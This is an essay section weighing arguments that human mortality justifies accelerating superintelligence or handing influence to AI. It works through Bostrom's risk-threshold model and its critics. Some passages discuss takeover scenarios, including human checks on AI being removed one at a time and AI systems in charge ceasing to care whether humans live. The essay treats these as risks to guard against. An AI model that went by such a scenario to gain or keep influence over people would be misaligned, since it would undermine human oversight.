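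## Does being mortal give people a reason to hand over to AI?

One argument for building AI sooner also rests on mortality. Very capable AI might find ways to stop ageing in time for some people now alive, so each year of delay means more deaths that a faster start could have prevented. The LessWrong essay *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* suggests that if such medicine came twelve months sooner, over 60 million more people might live to benefit from it.

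Matthew Barnett relies on this argument as well as on his comparison of AI with later generations. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) justifies faster development largely by the better medicine, greater prosperity and wider variety of products it would bring to the billions of people now alive. He notes that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone asks him to weigh effects billions of years away. Under this argument, unlike the comparison with later generations, people now alive stand to gain centuries of life.

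### The forty-year gamble

Suppose a woman of 45 expects to live another 40 years. Someone offers her a drug that will either kill her at once or let her live another 1,000. If the chance of death is *p*, the drug gives her (1 − *p*) × 1,000 years on average. That is more than 40 whenever *p* is below 96 per cent, so if she cared only about expected years, she would take the drug even if it had a 95 per cent chance of killing her.

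In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies the same reasoning to everyone now alive. This surprised many readers, because his earlier work did much to make human extinction a serious subject. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison. He argues from a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He claims only that this view is worth working out, not that it is correct.

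Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases expected lifespan as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. With equal quality the limit is 97.1 per cent. If life afterwards is twice as good, it is 98.6 per cent.

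The limit in the woman's case changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| What she is offered, or how she values it | Highest risk of death worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years instead of 40 | 96% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33% |
| If she survives, a 1 in 10 chance of 1,000 years, otherwise 40 | 71% |
| 1,000 years, with Bostrom's middle level of risk aversion | 91% |
| 1,000 years, with later years discounted at 3% a year | 30% |

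The size of the prize matters most. Bostrom also finds a limit of a third when success adds only 20 years. Even a remote chance of an enormous prize can justify a risk of death. If the woman had one chance in 1,000 of getting her 1,000 years and would otherwise live out her 40, she should accept a 2 per cent risk of dying today. This is a reason to be suspicious of the method, because many speculative projects can claim a one in a thousand chance of something enormous.

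Most people care more about their next ten years than about ten years that begin nine centuries from now. Bostrom allows for this by raising the amount of life to a power, 0.74 in his middle case, which he takes from health economics. This probably understates how cautious people are. Someone with 40 years left who valued years this way would accept a coin toss between dying today and living another 103. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would risk death on a coin toss to double their remaining lifespan. Economists estimated such exponents from choices about lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether they hold for lives of a thousand years.

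Discounting has a larger effect. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,000 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years about as much as 23. In Bostrom's model, where death can come at any time, the same rate lowers the limit from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. He concludes that such adjustments don't overturn his basic result, and 44 per cent is still an enormous risk. But it isn't obvious that people should care less about a year of their own life merely because it comes later.

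Some people think that a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have, but it gives little support to the idea that they would risk that time, since people who would give up no more than a month for excellent health may not want to risk the whole year for a longer life.

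The gamble's two outcomes also leave out fates worse than death. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that powerful people would align AI with themselves and dominate everyone else forever. Another replied that machines better than humans at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude, though not the possibility of cruelty. Longer lives would also prolong such a fate. If 1,000 years of it are as bad as 1,000 good years are good, the gamble beats 40 ordinary years only if the good outcome is over four percentage points more likely than the terrible one.

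### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after safety researchers have had more time, though some of those now alive will die in the meantime. Bostrom supposes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. If *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, the wait that gives people now alive the most expected years is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

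or no wait at all if this comes out negative. Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is only eight months. At 50 per cent, another year of work removes about five percentage points of risk, while one person in forty dies waiting. Once the risk is below about 19 per cent, a year's work removes less than two points, and waiting loses more years of life than it saves.

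In Bostrom's model, one in forty people (2.5 per cent) die each year, which is much too high for the near future. He puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is three quarters of 1 per cent of the world's population. The model's rate is over three times as high because it treats people as equally likely to die in every year of their lives. The average person may have 40 years left, but most of the deaths will come late in that period, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than he assumes. If the model used the real death rate, and let it rise as today's population ages, the best delay in the 20 per cent case would be roughly ten years instead of eight months.

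In the working paper version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version he calls this only "plausible", which seems more accurate.

A more detailed version of the model separates the years before developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a pause between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers can start studying the finished system. In his scenarios, they cut the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and far more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because developers who could also choose how quickly to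 reach AGI would often do best to hurry towards it and then pause before deploying it.

The advice depends on these rates, which are guesses. If researchers could learn as much from weaker systems as from the finished one, there would be much less reason to hurry. Developers who had rushed to finish the system would also have to pause then, with their rivals close behind. Bostrom admits that the leading company is probably only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause alone. He also warns that a badly designed pause could shift development to less careful groups or turn into a permanent ban.

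### Parents, children and people not yet born

The old, the ill and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier AI launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner. He suspects that the effects of family love on preferred timing roughly cancel out, because a grandfather may want to wait for his granddaughter's sake while she wants to hurry for his.

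But they don't have equal amounts to lose. Suppose he is 80 with 8 years left, she is 10 with 72 years left, and success would give each of them 20 more. If each considers only their own years, he could accept a risk of up to 71 per cent and she could accept only 22 per cent. If he counts her years equally with his own, his limit falls to 33 per cent. If success gave each of them 1,000 more years instead, the difference would nearly disappear. Bostrom's claim that family feeling cancels out is therefore safest when the gain in years is enormous.

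The granddaughter is also too young to consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay, the Swedish mathematical statistician Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants the agreement of a solid majority. He expects most people to refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, though his guess fits the polls in which many Americans said they would turn down treatments that would let them live to 120. Bostrom answers a similar complaint by pointing out that patients decide whether to have surgery and can still use an analysis of the risks. That is true, but a few AI developers could expose everyone to the risk without their consent.

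Häggström worries that people in positions like Amodei's will read the paper as encouragement. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised it in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, as a case for pursuing superintelligence despite some chance that it kills the species.

Bostrom says openly that his model leaves out people who don't exist yet. Including them can sharply lower the highest risk worth taking. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another ten thousand years with eight billion new people alive at any time, and that there is room for today's population to live on alongside them. If we count everyone's years equally, the highest risk worth taking falls from 96 per cent to about 9 per cent. If there isn't room, ageless people take places that newcomers would have filled, so their longer lives add nothing to the total, and any added risk of extinction only lowers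 the expected total.

Waiting is dangerous for future people too. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity, such as those from synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with these other risks. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If so, the people best placed to launch superintelligence may have a personal interest in launching it too early.

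One of Bostrom's critics on the forum argued that if earlier generations had applied his analysis, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Arithmetic gives this some support. If twenty generations had each taken a 2 per cent risk of extinction, the chance of the species dying out would have been about one in three. Each generation might have been right that the gamble raised its own life expectancy, but extinction would have prevented the people now alive from being born.

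Bostrom and his critics disagree about how much living people care about future generations. One critic cited plans to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and was confident that politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if the last people were happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones, whom they often leave with debts. Both can be right, since people may care much less about their descendants than about themselves and still refuse to risk losing all of them for a longer life.

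### AI medicine without AI succession

The gamble is about years of life and leaves out influence. Bostrom writes of superintelligence advising people on large decisions, which people would still make themselves. Häggström notes that Bostrom has not joined those who want AI to replace humanity. Bostrom's case supports a handover only with a further premise, the third of these four.

1. Everyone now alive will die of old age, or of something else first, unless medicine advances much faster.
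2. Only very advanced AI can make it advance fast enough.
3. People can't have such AI without passing most of their influence to AI systems.
4. The extra years are worth more to them than the influence.

The best case for the third premise starts from the difficulty of treating ageing, which may require a system that can design, run and interpret experiments, and choose the next one, better than any human biologist. Such a system could probably run a bank or a ministry too, and competition would push people to let it, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. The argument that people die during every delay adds to that pressure. At 170,000 deaths a day, a board that spends a month reviewing an AI's plan for a cure seems to let five million people die, and a parliament that spends a year on a law seems to let about 60 million die. Every human check then looks like an obstacle to saving people,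 and people might remove the checks one at a time until they had handed over most of their influence without ever deciding to.

However, AI can help discover treatments without deciding how they are used. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists all over the world without being given authority over any decisions. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a forum post about what slowing AI would cost, argued that medical AI need not resemble the language models that cause most of the worry, so people could slow those models and still get the medicine. The commenter conceded that a language model might one day automate medical research. But even a general system could propose drugs for people to test and a regulator to approve. This would be slower than letting the system decide alone, and some people would die while the trials ran, but trials also catch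 treatments that would have killed people.

Keeping some influence would protect the extra years of life. Suppose people hand over completely, and every year afterwards there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI systems in charge stop caring whether humans live. Life expectancy after a successful launch then falls from 1,400 years to about 93, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 per cent to 57. Anyone who hopes to live for centuries needs lasting influence over whoever supplies the treatment. Human rulers could be dangerous too, and a successionist might argue that AI systems would be safer. That argument would need evidence about how AI systems would govern, and their skill at medicine provides very little.

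The third premise may be true of the fastest route to longer lives, but nobody has shown that it is true of every route. Bostrom's own results suggest that another route would be worth looking for. In one of his scenarios, where the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fell to the same low level before anyone deployed AGI. He told commenters that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would be a good way to justify waiting longer, and that AI short of superintelligence might help. One commenter complained that he examines this possibility only as a side case, without estimating how likely biotechnology is to succeed on its own.

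### AI and ageing research by late 2026

Amodei made the best-known forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could compress up to a century of progress in biology into a decade or less, and suggested that this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The decade begins only when powerful AI arrives. Häggström says Amodei expects that perhaps as soon as late 2026 and perhaps a few years later, so it is too early to say that the forecast has failed. Nobody alive today can turn 150 before the late 2050s, but if Amodei is right, death rates among people in their seventies and eighties should fall steeply well before then.

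AI has already helped with early research. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company that Sam Altman has funded, announced that a specialised model had redesigned two of the proteins used to make old cells behave like young ones. The companies reported that the new versions worked far better than the natural ones in laboratory cells, which is still a long way from a treatment. The 2026 glaucoma trial grew out of mouse experiments published in 2020, before the current language models existed. The FoundMyFitness podcast page *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research* makes the modest claim that AI may help researchers analyse data, find drug targets and test candidates more efficiently.

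Less advanced AI might also extend lives, and very advanced AI might not do so quickly. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would soon lower death rates much, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. A superintelligence's treatments might face the same delays, but in his model death rates drop as soon as the launch succeeds.

### Can someone use both arguments?

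Successionists who compare AI with the next generation say that people will lose their influence anyway, because they will die. Successionists who stress the harm of delay hope that AI will stop people dying. If it does, handing over to AI becomes a much larger sacrifice. A man with 40 years left to live who cedes his influence gives up at most 40 years of it. If AI then lets him live for another 1,000 years, he gives up 1,000 years of influence that he could have kept, because he would not have lost it by dying.

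A successionist could answer that AI will either extend our lives or not. If it doesn't, we will die and others will succeed us, as always. If it does, we will get centuries of life in return for our influence. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the two arguments flatly contradict each other. But it leaves out two possibilities. AI systems could take over soon and shorten lives, or people could get the medicine and keep their influence. To rule out the second, the successionist again has to show that people can't get the medicine without the handover.

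Barnett can hold both arguments more easily because he uses them to answer different questions. He compares AI with later generations in terms of impartial value, and he argues for faster medicine in terms of what would be best for people now alive. He can consistently want AI to save those people, but he can't switch standpoints whenever one becomes awkward. If he accepts some risk of extinction because AI successors would also have value, he is no longer reasoning only from the interests of the living, most of whom would get nothing from those successors.

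The two arguments are harder to combine if the first is meant to make people calm about losing their place. Anyone who would risk human extinction to escape death doesn't accept death as a normal part of making way for others. They fail the avoidability test for their own death, so they can hardly cite humanity's acceptance of death as a reason for others to accept AI succession. They may still think a thousand years of comfortable retirement would be worth more than 40 years of influence, and many people might agree. But earlier generations never had that option, so how they made room for their children doesn't show whether we should take it.
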